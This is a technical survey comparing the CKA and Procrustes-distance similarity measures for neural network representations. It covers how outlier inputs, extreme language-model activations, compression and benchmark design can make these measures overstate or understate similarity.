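The cut-off of 0.95 does not carry over to fine-tuning either. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), models fine-tuned on the same clean data from different seeds had a CKA as low as 0.890. The rule for system prompts would count these models as changed, although sentiment models trained on clean data from three seeds all had an accuracy of 94.0 to 94.5 per cent. Training on corrupted data gave much lower CKA scores, between 0.11 and 0.42.

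High CKA scores can also mislead when they come from the wrong layers or inputs. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) studied merging, which combines the weights of separately fine-tuned models without further training. They fine-tuned eight copies of one language model, each to translate in one direction between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu. The average CKA between copies was at least 0.99 in the first 12 layers, but merging the four copies that translated from English largely failed. The best merged model averaged 3.6 on BLEU, which measures translation quality from 0 to 100, while the separate models averaged 18.2.

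CKA did detect the problem at the last layer, but only on the translated text, where the average score between one copy and the other three was between 0.10 and 0.25, depending on the language. On the English source text, the score at that layer was above 0.95. Even on the translated text, the average over the last nine layers was 0.80, which hides the drop at the last layer.

Merging worked better for translation into English, where all the copies produce the same language. The last-layer CKA scores on the translated text were between 0.78 and 0.89, and the best merged model kept about two thirds of the separate models' average BLEU score. CKA does not overstate the similarity here when it is measured at the layer and tokens involved in producing the translation. Scores at other layers and tokens can be high even when merging fails, because they measure other parts of the computation.

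### Compression

The clearest conflict between CKA and behaviour comes from compression. In *Beyond Output Matching*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stored a model's weights and activations in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run. They then tried to recover the lost accuracy in two ways. In the first, they trained the compressed model to match the original's output probabilities. In the second, they also rewarded high CKA with the original's layers. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, including its accuracy on AIME25, a mathematics competition.

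| Version | AIME25 accuracy, in per cent | Average CKA | Last-layer CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compressed | 62.9 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Compressed, trained on outputs | 68.5 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Compressed, trained on outputs and CKA | 72.3 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Compression lowered the model's accuracy by almost 17 percentage points, but its average CKA with the original still rounded to 1.00. Training on outputs then raised accuracy but lowered CKA. The least accurate of the three compressed versions therefore has the highest CKA with the original. Judged by behaviour, that score is too high, and no cut-off would correct the ranking.

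The pattern was less stark in a second model, Nemotron 3 Nano. Training on outputs again raised AIME25 accuracy, from 85.0 to 87.9 per cent, while average CKA fell from 0.993 to 0.958. But the version trained on both outputs and CKA had the highest accuracy and the highest CKA of the three. Adding CKA to the training objective improved AIME25 accuracy in both models, so keeping CKA high can be useful, though it does not guarantee good performance. Tu and colleagues do not claim that higher CKA must mean higher accuracy.

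These results do not show that CKA's weighting of components is the cause. A competition problem can require a long chain of reasoning, in which small errors accumulate from one token to the next. No measure that compares activations on the same tokens captures that accumulation. Tu and colleagues did not report Procrustes distance, so whether it would have ranked the versions correctly is unknown.

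Tu and colleagues' use of one row per token may also have contributed. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that a few tokens in a language model's intermediate layers can have activations several orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If compression preserved these large activations, they alone could keep CKA near 1, though neither study tested this.

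## A few extreme inputs that dominate the score

A handful of inputs can produce a large principal component. If two layers respond to the same few inputs with very large activations, CKA can be near 1 however much the layers differ on the rest. If each layer has different extreme inputs, CKA can be near 0 even though the layers are similar on all the others. The first error is judged by how similar the layers are on the remaining inputs, and the second mostly by whether the network's outputs have changed. Procrustes distance is less sensitive than CKA to moderate outliers, but sufficiently extreme ones distort it too.

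### How a few inputs produce a large component

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so an input 100 times as far from the mean as usual adds as much to the variance as 10,000 ordinary inputs. The table shows how far a small share of the inputs must move away from the rest, all in the same direction, for that direction to hold 90 per cent of the variance. Distances are measured in multiples of an ordinary input's typical distance from the mean.

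| Share of inputs that move | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 |
| 1 per cent | 30 |
| One in 10,000 | 300 |

Distances like these may look far-fetched, but large image networks and language models both produce very large activations for some inputs.

### Blocks of near-identical layers

The first sign of the problem was a pattern in image networks. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets (convolutional networks with shortcut connections between layers) on CIFAR-10 and other image sets. They varied the depth from 14 to 164 layers on CIFAR-10 and the width up to ten times the standard, and trained each design with ten random seeds. They computed CKA between every pair of layers within a network and plotted the scores as a heatmap.

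In small networks, the heatmap looked like a checkerboard, but in wide or deep ones it had a large bright square, meaning that many consecutive layers had CKA scores close to 1 with one another. Nguyen and colleagues called this the block structure. It depended on the network's size relative to its training data, since narrower networks also developed it when trained on fewer images.

Within a block, the first principal component explained most of the variance and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. Removing it from the representations almost eliminated the block.

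Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith later traced this component to particular images in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022). They calculated each test image's position along the first component. Most images had small values, but a few, which they called dominant datapoints, had values orders of magnitude above the median. In one 164-layer network, the dominant images all had blue backgrounds, and the same images dominated throughout the block.

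Removing the most dominant 10 per cent of images from the CKA calculation eliminated the block in all three 164-layer networks examined. In one of them, removing 1 per cent was enough. The near-perfect scores therefore depended on a small minority of the test images.

A further test confirmed the role of the background. The researchers filled a whole image with the colour of a dominant image's top-left pixel. This plain blue image produced even larger activations than the original photograph, while a plain white one had much less effect on that network.

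CKA overstated how similarly the layers in these blocks represent most images, but for classification the layers were similar. Linear probes improved little from one layer to the next inside a block, and removing groups of layers from the middle of the network barely lowered its accuracy. The inflated score would therefore still have helped a researcher choose layers to prune.

### A shared outlier and an unshared one

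A small example shows how dominant inputs affect CKA and NBS. Suppose two layers each have one component with 90 per cent of the variance and ten with 1 per cent each. They share the large component, but the small components of one layer are at right angles to those of the other. The formulas for replaced components then give a CKA of 0.81/0.811, or about 0.999, and an NBS of 0.90.

Now suppose that the large component comes entirely from 1 per cent of the inputs. The two layers have nothing in common on the other 99 per cent, so both scores fall to about 0 if the extreme inputs are removed. NBS correctly gives the share of the variance that the layers have in common, but its score of 0.90 is nearly as misleading as CKA's 0.999 as a guide to how similarly the layers represent a typical input.

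The opposite error occurs if the layers share all ten small components but not the large one:

| What the two layers share | CKA | NBS | Both scores without the extreme inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the large component | 0.999 | 0.90 | about 0 |
| Only the ten small components | 0.001 | 0.10 | about 1 |

Something like the second row may happen between networks trained from different seeds. The dominant images had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another of the same design. Nguyen and colleagues found that layers inside the blocks looked highly dissimilar across seeds. Their 2020 experiments had already shown that layers outside the blocks were more alike. A network's dominant images can therefore raise the scores between its own layers and lower its scores with other networks.

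To test whether networks need a dominant component, the researchers trained them with a penalty on any layer whose first component exceeded 20 per cent of the variance. The block structure disappeared without any loss of accuracy. With the penalty, accuracy went from 94.4 to 94.5 per cent for a 164-layer network on CIFAR-10, and from 74.1 to 75.1 per cent for a 218-layer network on CIFAR-100. The penalised networks were also more similar across seeds. That fits the idea that dominant images had been hiding some of the similarity, but the penalty may also have changed what the networks learned.

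### What happens when a group of inputs moves

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived how low CKA can fall for this reason. They start with a representation X and make a copy. In the copy, a subset S of the inputs stays where it is, and all the others move a distance c in one direction. If ρ is the share of inputs in S and PR is the participation ratio of X, then as c grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

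CKA → ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √PR

Here ‖mean of S‖ is the distance from the centre of S to the centre of the whole dataset, and the mean of ‖x‖² is the average squared distance of all inputs from the dataset's centre.

This happens because the movement adds a component to the copy that depends only on whether an input moved. Once c is large enough, this component holds almost all the copy's variance. CKA then measures how much of X's structure separates the moved inputs from the rest, which is usually little.

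The same reasoning gives a limit for Procrustes distance. This calculation is not in the paper. The copy reduces to a single component, so XᵀY has only one singular value that matters, and

NBS → √(ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²))

The limit for CKA is therefore the square of the limit for NBS, multiplied by √PR. A group that has moved far enough affects both measures.

Davari and colleagues describe two special cases. In one, only one point moves relative to the rest. In the other, S and the remaining inputs belong to different classes, and the movement is parallel to the boundary between them. A linear classifier that separated the classes before the move then still separates them with the same margin. The movement also has no effect on the next layer of a network if none of that layer's weights respond to that direction. A low score would then understate how similar the representations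 are, judged by the network's outputs.

### Whether Procrustes distance escapes

Suppose 10,000 inputs have a participation ratio of 25, and one input of average size is moved far away. In the formula, ρ is 1/10,000 and the ratio of squared distances is 1. CKA then tends to 0.0001 × 5, or about 0.0005, and NBS tends to √0.0001, or 0.01. Both scores fall nearly to zero, although the other 9,999 inputs have not moved relative to one another.

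The distances needed differ more. The next table gives them for 25 equal components and a move in a new direction, again in multiples of the typical distance from the mean.

| Distance moved by one input in 10,000 | CKA | NBS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 300 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.11 |
| No limit | 0.0005 | 0.01 |

At a distance of 100, NBS is still 0.71, while CKA has fallen to 0.20. At that distance, the outlier's component has as much variance as the other 25 components combined, but its squared variance is 25 times the sum of their squared variances.

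Davari and colleagues used artificial data to test how CKA responds when a whole group of points moves. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional unit cube and another 10,000 from an identical cube beside it, then moved the second cube in a random direction. The points within each cube kept their positions relative to one another, and a gap still separated the cubes, but CKA between the original and shifted data soon dropped below 0.2.

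The researchers did not compute Procrustes distance for the cubes, but their description is precise enough to calculate both scores:

| Distance the second cube moves | CKA | NBS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 0.11 | 0.06 |

(A typical point lies about 9 units from the centre of its cube.)

Procrustes distance does much better here for moderate moves. It does worse in the limit, because √PR is about 31 and raises CKA but not NBS. So neither measure is more robust at every distance.

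It is debatable whether a score should stay high in this test. The distance between two groups is part of a representation's geometry, and someone interested in overall geometry may want a measure to reflect it. The low scores are wrong only if similarity means that the same classifier still works, or that each input keeps its neighbours.

Davari and colleagues showed the conflict with classification more directly, using real activations. They recorded the last hidden layer of a nine-layer network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then moved the activations for one class at a time without crossing any boundary between classes. CKA between the original and altered activations fell to almost 0, yet a single linear classifier was more than 90 per cent accurate on both. Moving the activations for just one image also lowered CKA drastically, but only at much greater distances, as the calculation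 for a single outlier suggests.

### Choosing the score in advance

CKA can also be raised or lowered on purpose. Davari and colleagues took a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained it with two objectives. One kept its outputs close to those of the original, and the other pushed the CKA scores between its layers towards a chosen pattern. They also tested the retrained network on CIFAR-10C, a set of corrupted photographs.

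| Version of the network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent | Average accuracy on CIFAR-10C, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.9 | 66.0 |
| High CKA between first and last layers | 85.4 | 65.7 |
| High CKA between all layers | 85.5 | 66.0 |
| Low CKA between all layers | 85.4 | 65.5 |

The researchers could make the heatmap resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot while keeping accuracy above 85 per cent. They also gave wide ResNet-34 networks the heatmap of a narrow one, which removed the patterns associated with width. Accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.4 percentage points.

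The optimisation specified target scores but not how to reach them. When the researchers plotted the last hidden layer of the version with high CKA everywhere, they found that many images from one class had moved far from the rest, which is the kind of change the theorem describes.

These experiments show that a network's accuracy only weakly constrains the CKA scores between its layers. They don't show that ordinary training produces such scores, since ordinary training doesn't optimize for them. Manipulating the scores also sometimes reduced accuracy. In a vision transformer, lowering CKA between all blocks cut accuracy from 88.7 to 85.2 per cent. Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications. They advise more caution when the training procedure is unknown, as with models downloaded from the internet, and recommend using several measures.

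A displaced group of inputs can also raise Procrustes scores, though probably less easily. Suppose two layers share one displaced group and are otherwise unrelated, with the remaining variance spread evenly over ten components. CKA reaches 0.99 when the group accounts for 76 per cent of the variance, but NBS doesn't reach 0.99 until the group accounts for 99 per cent, which means moving it about 5.6 times as far.

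### High scores in early layers

Davari and colleagues report another case of overstated similarity that their theorem does not explain. They compared three networks of the same design: one that had learned to classify CIFAR-10 images, one that had memorised random labels for those images, and one that was untrained. In the early layers, CKA between the first network and each of the other two was relatively high. The result held over five seeds.

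The filters in these layers, the small patterns that a convolutional network detects, were visibly different. Linear probes also showed that the layers were not equally useful for classifying images, so CKA was too high if similarity is judged by decodable information.

A possible explanation is that early layers stay close to the input. Even random filters preserve broad differences between images, such as overall brightness, and these differences may supply the largest components in all three networks. The experiment did not test this explanation or include Procrustes distance.

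### Very large activations in language models

Language models produce outliers far larger than most of those in the tables above. Many models add a special token to the start of every text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined six models in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* and found that the first token's activations jump by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers. They proved that a token this large must create a dominant singular value, which leaves the activation matrix nearly one-dimensional.

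They then tested the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing one sublayer's contribution to the first token. The token stayed at most about twice as large as the others, and the variance was no longer concentrated in one direction.

The study did not compute CKA or centre the activations, but centring hardly changes a single extreme row among hundreds. The effect on both scores is easy to work out. Take a text of 512 tokens and compare two layers in which the first token is extreme. Suppose that the layers' activations for the other 511 tokens are completely unrelated:

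| Size of the first token relative to the others | CKA, at least | NBS, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 0.997 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 times | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |

Procrustes distance doesn't avoid the problem in the second row. The calculation applies to comparisons that have one row per token and include the first token, so it doesn't apply if a researcher records only the last token of each text.

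For this to happen, the same token must be extreme in both layers, but its activations can point in different directions because both measures ignore rotations. This condition seems easy to meet within a model. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that once the extreme token appears in Qwen3-4B, its activations keep almost the same size and direction through the following middle layers and hardly vary between inputs. This would give many layers a shared dominant component, much as the blue backgrounds did in the image network.

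*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) supports part of this account. In Llama 2 chat models, the largest component was nearly identical across layers, but CKA still varied. Its rises and falls followed the top three components, and the match disappeared when the comparison covered the top ten, so CKA responded to very few components in these models.

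The problem also affects comparisons between different models. *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Before distillation, the middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B had a CKA of 0.99, although the smaller model scored 24.5 per cent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and the larger one scored 82.9 per cent.

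The models could process a problem similarly in their middle layers and diverge later, so the gap in accuracy alone does not prove that 0.99 is too high. A better reason for doubt is that the largest neuron's average activation in each model was about 50 times the median. When Yang and colleagues removed the largest 1 per cent of neurons, the best-matching pairs of layers changed, and another similarity score, the cosine used in distillation, dropped from 0.88 to 0.29.

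In language models, removing a few neurons also shrinks the extreme tokens described in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, because those neurons make the tokens large. The effect therefore overlaps with that of removing the tokens themselves. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) takes a similar precaution with Gemma 3 models. It sets an extreme neuron to zero before comparing how the models represent negation in four languages, because that neuron had substantially inflated the cosine similarities.

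However, the model uses these extreme activations, so they are not measurement errors. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suppressed the first token's extreme activations in Llama 3 8B, the model's attention heads also stopped concentrating on that token. A comparison that excludes the outliers describes the other tokens better but omits part of how the model works.

### Measures that limit the influence of outliers

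Some newer measures prevent a few inputs from dominating the score by discarding some information about distance. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) computes the share of input triplets for which both representations agree on which of two inputs is closer to the third. Unrelated representations therefore score about 0.5.

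An extreme input can affect only the triplets that contain it. Soares and colleagues proved a bound that limits the change in the score to 0.0003 if one input in 10,000 is an outlier, and to about 0.03 in either direction if 1 per cent of the inputs are. CKA and NBS have no comparable guarantee, since a single input can move either of them across almost its whole range.

Another approach compares each input only with its nearest neighbours. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, repeated the experiment with two separated groups. Standard CKA fell as the groups moved apart, while two versions restricted to neighbours levelled off at a higher value. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, restricting CKA to neighbours also weakened the block structure in the later layers. However, such measures miss real changes in the distance between groups.

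## Benchmarks that test many measures at once

Procrustes distance did better than CKA when Ding and colleagues deleted components from BERT, but larger comparisons don't show that it is better in general. In ReSi, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, each of the two does better than the other about half the time. In a study of image networks, both agree well with differences in behaviour, Procrustes distance slightly more so. A third study produced networks that differ in internal organisation and robustness, and neither measure detected the difference.

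### How ReSi sets the right answer

Klabunde and colleagues built ReSi from 14 network architectures and seven datasets. Four of the architectures are graph networks, which classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another. Three are language models: BERT, its variant ALBERT, and the larger SmolLM2. The other seven are image networks.

Each test relies on an assumption about which representations should be more alike:

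| Test | What varies | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Training seed | Give lower similarity to models whose accuracies differ more |
| Output difference | Training seed | Give lower similarity to models whose individual predictions differ more |
| Random labels | Share of training labels replaced at random | Give higher similarity to models trained with the same share |
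| Shortcuts | How reliably an added feature reveals the label | Give higher similarity to models trained with the same reliability |
| Augmentation | Amount of distortion in the training data | Give higher similarity to models trained with the same amount |
| Layer order | Depth within one model | Give higher similarity to layers that are closer together |

In the shortcut test for images, Klabunde and colleagues added a coloured dot to each training picture. For some groups of networks, the colour always matched the picture's class, and for others it matched only some of the time or never. The test pictures had dots of random colours, so a network that had learned to rely on the dot lost accuracy. The researchers used these drops to check that the groups behaved differently, and they left out most groups that overlapped.

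The benchmark reports a Spearman rank correlation for the first two tests and the last, and the area under a precision-recall curve for the other three. This area is 1 if every pair of models from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. With three groups of five models, guessing would give about 0.29, because 30 of the 105 possible pairs come from the same group.

All of ReSi's tests, like the layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues, depend only on the order of the scores. They can therefore show whether CKA ranks pairs correctly, but not whether its values are too high.

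### CKA and Procrustes distance, test by test

Klabunde and colleagues ranked the 24 measures in every combination of test, dataset and architecture, then ordered them by median rank:

| Measure | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 11th | 1st | 8th |
| Procrustes distance | 10th | 7th | 6th |
| Angular Procrustes | 9th | 6th | 3rd |
| Procrustes distance without scaling to unit size | 5th | 4th | 11th |
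| Distance correlation | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd |

No measure comes first in more than one domain. The top measures for graphs and vision both compare each input's nearest neighbours. Distance correlation is the most consistent measure, although it never comes first. It is calculated almost the same way as CKA, from centred tables of the distances between inputs, and would equal linear CKA if those distances were squared.

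Small gaps in rank in this table mean very little. The angular form of Procrustes distance always puts pairs in the same order as the ordinary form, so the two should do equally well on every test. But they are three places apart in vision, which must come from ties or numerical error. CKA and Procrustes distance are only two places apart in vision and one place apart on graphs, so only their gap in language looks substantial.

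The benchmark gives no ranks for individual tests, but Klabunde and colleagues list the underlying scores in their appendix. Averaging these over datasets and architectures gives the following results, with CKA first in each cell and Procrustes distance second:

| Test | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.00 / **0.02** | **0.28** / 0.20 | 0.11 / **0.13** |
| Output difference | 0.19 / **0.26** | **0.34** / 0.29 | 0.29 / **0.31** |
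| Random labels | **0.62** / 0.54 | 0.81 / **0.84** | **0.65** / 0.61 |
| Shortcuts | 0.71 / **0.73** | **0.67** / 0.65 | 0.97 / **0.98** |
| Augmentation | **0.80** / 0.73 | **0.58** / 0.54 | **0.71** / 0.66 |
| Layer order | 0.81 / **0.89** | 0.96 / **0.98** | **0.80** / 0.75 |

(The language results use the token that feeds the classifier. The vision result for random labels covers CIFAR-100 only. Output difference means the divergence between the models' predicted probabilities.)

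Each measure leads in nine of the 18 cells, and no gap is larger than 0.08. Of the 168 individual comparisons behind these averages, Procrustes distance leads in 72, CKA leads in 66, and 30 are tied to two decimal places. Augmentation is the only test on which the same measure leads in all three domains, and that measure is CKA.

CKA ranks first in language even though it doesn't consistently beat Procrustes distance. Its rank may partly reflect a second set of language results, for which the researchers averaged BERT's and ALBERT's activations over all tokens. In those results, CKA ranks first in seven of the eight correlations with differences in the models' accuracy or predictions.

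The averages also hide large differences between individual networks. On a citation graph of computer science papers, CKA perfectly separates groups of networks trained on different shares of random labels, for each of three architectures, while Procrustes distance scores between 0.73 and 0.83. But at ordering the layers of GraphSAGE, one of those architectures, on the same graph, Procrustes distance scores 0.99 and CKA only 0.46. Testing only one of these cases would misleadingly suggest that one measure is much better.

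Neither measure detects accuracy differences between seeds well. In vision, their correlations average only 0.11 and 0.13. Both averages would be below 0.1 without one large vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, for which both correlations are about 0.9.

The random-label test has another flaw on graphs, because it treats networks trained on the same share of random labels as similar even though each seed also draws its own random labels. Two networks in the fully random group have therefore memorised different answers. There is little reason to expect them to be similar, yet a measure that correctly rates them as dissimilar loses points. This could explain part of CKA's lead on the citation graph, but checking would require the similarity scores for individual pairs of networks.

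### Agreement with behaviour in image networks

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared eight measures on 19 image networks. Most of the networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and several were untrained versions with random weights.

The researchers used 20 image sets, which ranged from silhouettes of ImageNet objects to photographs of flowers and faces. For each set, they trained a linear classifier on a late layer of every network. They then compared the classifiers' answers, for instance by checking whether two of them made mistakes on the same images. This produced a table of behavioural similarities between all pairs of networks, which they correlated with the similarities from each measure:

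| Measure | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Procrustes distance and CKA are much closer to each other than either is to linear regression or CCA, and the gap of 0.04 between them is hard to attribute to the way they weight components. Bo and colleagues entered Procrustes similarity as 1 minus the unsquared distance, but CKA in its raw form. If their r is the ordinary linear correlation, as the notation suggests, it depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. The square root in Procrustes distance spreads out scores near 1, which may explain some of the gap. A rank correlation would remove this effect, and Bo and colleagues suggest trying one in future work.

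The study mostly tests whether a measure can detect large differences. Bo and colleagues used d′ to quantify how well each measure separates two groups. It is the distance between the groups' average scores relative to their spread. Procrustes distance separated trained from untrained networks with a d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA. The behavioural comparisons all separated trained from untrained networks with a d′ of at least 1.68, but none exceeded 0.61 for convolutional networks against transformers.

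In the study by Bo and colleagues, a measure can therefore correlate well with behaviour largely by separating untrained networks from trained ones. Training probably changes large and small components alike in such late layers, so how a measure weights them would matter little. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully explore finer differences, such as those between random initialisations. CKA is most likely to overstate similarity in those cases.

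### A difference that neither measure detects

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, an ICML workshop paper, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) changed how a network distributes computation across its neurons. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, some with a second training objective.

For this objective, they listed each neuron's responses to a batch of images, scaled the list to length 1, and noted which digit the neuron responded to most. The objective made the lists more similar for neurons that preferred the same digit and less similar for neurons that preferred different ones. As a result, each neuron specialised in a single digit, whereas neurons in ordinary networks often respond to several. Each group had 20 networks with different seeds, and accuracy stayed at about 98.5 per cent in both groups.

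| | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 | No |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.958 | 0.961 | No |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 | No |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 | Yes |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits, in per cent | 31.8 | 28.2 | Yes |

(The four similarity scores use ordinary networks as the reference in both columns. Procrustes R² is the share of variance that the alignment explains.)

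CKA is as high between a specialised network and an ordinary one as it is between two ordinary networks. Procrustes R² is slightly lower for the specialised networks and varies more between seeds, but the difference in R² is only about one standard error.

Both measures can miss this kind of change. Suppose one neuron responds only to zeros and another only to ones. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees gives one neuron that adds the original responses and one that subtracts them. Each new neuron responds to both digits, so neither is specialized. But the rotation preserves every distance between images, so CKA is exactly 1 and the Procrustes distance is exactly 0. Weighting the principal components differently would not help, because any measure that ignores rotations gives the same result.

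Gromov–Wasserstein similarity can detect a rotation because it compares distances between neurons instead of distances between images. Ignoring rotations is a drawback for a researcher who wants to know what individual neurons do.

Rotation alone does not explain the lower accuracy on blurred digits. If the next layer's weights rotated to match, the network's outputs would stay the same on every image. Perhaps the two groups represent clear digits similarly but blurred digits differently, in which case a score computed on clear digits would not reflect that difference. The accuracy gap is also modest, at under four percentage points.

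Bertram and colleagues found a related problem when they compared full sets of neurons recorded from the retina and visual cortex of mice with small subsets of those neurons. CKA and representational similarity analysis stayed near their maximum with only 5 per cent of the neurons, even when the researchers picked them at random. The other measures reached that level when the researchers picked the most informative neurons. CKA's emphasis on large components, which a few neurons can often reproduce, may explain its results, but the study did not test this.

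Another test compared samples spread across all types of neuron with samples drawn from a few clusters of similar neurons. The similarity scores were generally near their maximum for both. In one set of recordings from the visual cortex, however, a nearest-neighbour classifier was 80 per cent accurate with the spread-out sample and 20 per cent accurate with the clustered one. Near-maximum scores are too high in such a case if they are judged by decodable information, and switching from CKA to Procrustes distance would not generally fix this.

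### Why the verdicts differ

Whether CKA or Procrustes distance does better in a benchmark depends on where in the spectrum the important and unimportant differences lie. In ReSi's group tests, for instance, differences in training data are important and differences between seeds are noise. The two tests based on accuracy and outputs instead measure how well each method detects meaningful differences between seeds.

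The running example, with variances of 90, 5, 3 and 2 per cent, shows how this can reverse a verdict. Suppose that a change of seed replaces either the 5 per cent or the 2 per cent component with noise, while a change of training data adds noise with 1 per cent of the total variance to the largest component. Then suppose the reverse. A change of seed now adds noise to the largest component, with either 0.2 or 1 per cent of the total variance, and a change of training data replaces the 2 per cent component. The formulas from the section on single components give these scores for a comparison with the original network:

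| Seeds change | Training data changes | CKA, same data | CKA, different data | NBS, same data | NBS, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small components | Largest component | 0.997 or 0.9995 | 0.986 or 0.989 | 0.95 or 0.98 | 0.945 or 0.975 |
| Largest component | A small component | 0.989 or 0.998 | 0.989 or 0.997 | 0.995 or 0.999 | 0.975 or 0.979 |

In the first row, CKA separates the networks perfectly because both its scores for networks trained on the same data are higher than both its scores for networks trained on different data. NBS fails because changing the seed affects it more than changing the data does. In the second row, NBS separates the networks perfectly and CKA fails. A benchmark would therefore favour CKA if it had more cases like the first row, and Procrustes distance if it had more like the second.

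The deletion test by Ding and colleagues resembles the second row because it removes the smallest components first. For the other benchmarks, the connection to the spectrum is an inference. CKA's lead on augmentation in all three domains would make sense if distorted training data mainly altered the large components. Memorising random labels might instead change many components, because the network has to tell apart inputs with no relevant difference. Klabunde and colleagues did not report the networks' spectra, so their results can't confirm either explanation.

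Different seeds don't always change the same part of the spectrum. In the very deep image networks that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the largest component came from different images in different seeds. But fine-tuning BERT from one pretrained model with different seeds may leave the largest components much the same. Treating seed variation as a single kind of noise could therefore favour one measure for image networks and the other for language models.

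Differences in architecture may depend less on the spectrum than on how individual neurons behave. In the study by Bo and colleagues, soft matching, which pairs up individual neurons and does not allow arbitrary rotations, best distinguished convolutional networks from transformers, with an average d′ of 1.61. This may be because architecture affects which neurons carry a piece of information more than it affects the distances between inputs, much as the added objective did in the MNIST networks.

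Results also depend on the layer and task. Ding and colleagues found that Procrustes distance did better than CKA in BERT's later layers on the misleading sentence pairs of HANS. ReSi uses only the last hidden layer, except in its layer-order test, and measures accuracy on ordinary test data. In its accuracy test for language models, CKA scores higher, 0.28 to Procrustes distance's 0.20. These results are compatible because networks that differ on misleading sentences need not differ in the same way on ordinary ones.

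Klabunde and colleagues have released their trained models, so researchers could test the spectral explanation directly by measuring how much of the difference between each pair of networks lies in the large components and how much in the small ones. If the explanation is right, CKA should do better when the groups differ mainly in the large components and the seeds differ mainly in the small ones. Procrustes distance should do better in the opposite case.

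## Choosing and combining measures

CKA and Procrustes distance weight components differently, so a researcher usually learns more from both than from either one. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Decide which difference would matter, and choose the inputs and layers before computing any score. A score can be too high only by some such standard, and picking the best layer afterwards raises scores.
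2. Plot each layer's spectrum and compute its participation ratio. A low ratio warns that CKA will reflect only a few components.
3. Compute CKA and NBS and report both as angular scores. On a shared scale, the arccosine can't pass for a difference between the measures.
4. Compute the same scores for random halves of the inputs, for another training seed and for shuffled inputs. These baselines replace a fixed threshold, since Cloos and colleagues found none that worked across measures and datasets.
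5. Recompute the scores without the largest components, and again without the most extreme inputs. This shows whether a few directions or inputs produced the result.
6. Finish with a probe or a behavioural test of the difference chosen at the start. Neither score shows whether a layer holds a particular piece of information.

Davari and colleagues show that CKA can easily change while a network's behaviour stays the same, so they recommend using several measures. This helps only if the measures fail in different ways. CKA and Procrustes distance both ignore rotations and constant shifts, and a sufficiently extreme input dominates both. Even when they agree, the representations may still differ by a rotation or shift, or one extreme input may account for both results.

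### Choosing inputs and layers

The choice of inputs can affect a result more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared 27 representations of speech in 15 languages. Some came from trained models, others from untrained networks or fixed spectral features of the sound. Each row of a matrix stood for a vowel category, averaged over many recordings. The resonances of the vocal tract give every vowel a position that doesn't depend on any model, so the researchers could check each representation against those positions.

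The gap of interest between representations was 0.0545. Gaps from two random choices of five English vowel categories differed by 0.146 on average, while the number of categories made no measurable difference. Changing the similarity measure had a smaller effect than changing which categories were chosen. The advantage of trained models over spectral features, as a share of the range between an untrained network's score and a perfect score, was 9.4 per cent under representational similarity analysis, 8.7 per cent under CKA and 6.7 per cent under Procrustes distance.

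Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that what researchers compare matters more than how they compare it. Their results support this better for the size of a gap than for rankings. The rankings of representations from two random sets of 14 English categories had a correlation of 0.926. Switching from representational similarity analysis to Procrustes distance changed the English ranking more, with a correlation of 0.872. The choice of categories changed the ranking more than the choice of measure only when there were very few categories, with a correlation of 0.539 for sets of five.

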